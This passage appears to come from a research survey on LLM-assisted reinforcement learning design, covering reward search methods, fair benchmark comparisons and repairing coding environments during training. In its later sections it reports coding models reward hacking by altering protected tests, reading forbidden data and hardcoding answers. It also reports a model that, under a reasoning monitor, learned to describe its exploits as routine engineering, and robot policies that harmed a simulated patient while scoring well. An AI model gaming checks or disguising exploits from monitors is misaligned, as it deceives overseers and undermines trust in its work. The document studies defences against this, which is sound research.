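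FARL also uses training to test its own diagnoses. In one task, a simulated hand has to pick up a ball and carry it to a target, but trained agents often failed to carry it. The language model's diagnosis was that the observation was possibly too complicated, and its proposed fix was to remove seven of the 111 numbers. FARL trained agents on both versions with the same reward, settings and seeds. The hand carried the ball in 38% of episodes with the shorter observation, compared with 60% with the original. Someone reading the code might well have accepted the change, since simpler observations often help.

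Jin and colleagues then changed the learning algorithm's settings, and final success rose to 97.1% with the full observation and 90.9% with the shorter one.

None of these systems designs the action function. *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes LOAM, which uses a language model to propose both what the agent observes and which actions it can take. LOAM then uses racing, which compares candidates during training and prioritizes those that look most promising. Yoon and colleagues report that LOAM's designs led to faster learning and better final performance than hand-designed ones on simulated humanoids and other robots. Racing saves computation, but it could drop a candidate that improves slowly at first, like the one in FARL's puzzle.

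### Comparing the searches fairly

Published scores don't show which of these methods is best, because the searches used different amounts of training. On the hand task, FARL scored 97.1%, while Eureka and LIMEN both scored 0%. Each final policy trained for 5 million steps, but FARL's search used 408 million, compared with 110 million for Eureka and 55 million for LIMEN. FARL was also the only one of the three that could change the algorithm.

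Jin and colleagues also removed parts of FARL to see what each contributed. Without the ability to change the algorithm, it never solved the key-and-door puzzle. However, that search used 22 million steps, compared with 73 million for the full version, so the shorter search may also have contributed to the failure.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tries to make such comparisons fair. It reimplements 14 reward design methods in one framework, so that methods share code wherever they make the same choice, and compares six of them with equal budgets for training policies. REvolve, which evolves a population of reward functions, did best on three of four groups of tasks, while the other five methods performed surprisingly similarly to one another.

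The same study tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy from the moment when its own reward was highest
- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

The researchers then added five fairly simple choices to an existing method after trying 24 combinations on four tasks. Two versions of the resulting method took first and second place in the overall ranking, even when the tasks used for tuning were left out. Excluding those tasks matters for the same reason that retraining a winner with new seeds does.

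High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the agents had completed the task. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the benchmark score on simple arm tasks (0.78) but poorly on humanoid tasks (0.26). Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned about as much. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

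Two raters from the research team are a small sample, but the force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on their judgement. The benchmark's designers wrote the score by hand and evidently left out something that matters. A search that optimises this score will keep the policies that exploit the omission, so the problem of reward design remains, but in the success measure. The measure is often easier to write than a reward, since it can be based on a whole episode and doesn't have to guide learning.

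### Repairing environments during training

In training language models to write code, the agent's own attempts can reveal errors in the verifier while the run continues. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, use these attempts to repair the environment. A repair starts only when an attempt passes the tests and a program finds evidence such as the following:

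- the attempt changed protected tests or settings
- it read data that a solution shouldn't need
- it interfered with how the tests compare answers or count results
- it behaves differently in a clean copy of the environment.

When an environment has only two or three tests, the program also gives several passing solutions new inputs and looks for disagreements.

The attempt that triggers a repair keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding what it did. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, then writes a change to the environment. The change may not alter the task description, the required function signatures or the meaning of the existing tests. It takes effect only if the exploit now fails while the reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass.

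These conditions also protect against false alarms. If the program wrongly flags a correct solution, a repair would have to reject that solution and still accept the reference solution, which is impossible as long as the tests treat all correct solutions alike. In two of the training runs, 448 repairs began with a false alarm, and all of them failed the checks. However, the assumption can fail if a repair adds an overly strict test, like those Liu and colleagues found. Such a repair could pass both checks while rejecting some correct solutions.

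Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 small Python projects. They measured how many of 120 other tasks it could solve honestly in at least one of eight attempts. Those tasks still had their loopholes.

| Approach | Reward hacking during training | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| No reward for flagged attempts | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leaving flagged attempts out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
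| Repair before training, one task at a time | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, one task at a time | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Waiting for training to expose the loopholes helped a lot when the system repaired each task separately. Before training, it fixed only nine of the 256 projects. Most of that advantage disappeared once the system could copy a repair to similar projects. Repairs before training then covered 192 projects and reduced hacking as much as waiting did. The remaining five-point gap in tasks solved is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely, and those intervals reflect variation between tasks, not between training runs.

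Copying worked well partly because the 256 projects shared only eight kinds of loophole, with 32 projects for each. Real collections of projects are probably more varied. The model had also seen 3,000 examples of reward hacking before the experiment, which made hacking more likely.

The case for repair during training is stronger for environments whose only weakness was too few tests. In one task, the model returned a constant that was right for both public examples and wrong for larger inputs. It had not touched any protected file, so the ordinary checks found nothing. The system then compared passing solutions on new inputs, found that they disagreed, and added tests. On 32 tasks of this kind, hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

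### Pilot runs that announce loopholes

Another proposal is to run a pilot in which the designer instructs the model to report any loophole it finds or uses. The designer then closes these loopholes before the main training run. The reports could save the designer from searching through thousands of attempts, and may describe the fault directly.

Lu and colleagues did not test such a pilot, but their experiments suggest that the model must not lose any reward for announcing a loophole. In one of their runs, a language model read each attempt, including the reasoning, and removed the reward if it suspected hacking. Hacking didn't decrease, and the model being trained learned to describe its exploits as routine engineering. The share of passing attempts whose code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%.

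The pilot also has to run long enough for reward hacking to appear. Without any defence, hacking stayed rare for about 50 updates and became common around update 72, so a pilot of 30 updates would have missed most of it. If labelled earlier runs are available, SimHack's forecasts could help choose the pilot's length.

The main run should also start from the original model. When Lu and colleagues began repairing environments for a model that had already learned to hack, its hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two updates, but it still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on unrepaired tasks.

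A pilot can reveal only the loopholes that the model identifies as loopholes. If the prompt's metadata leaks the answer, the model may use the leak like any ordinary part of the task, without flagging it.
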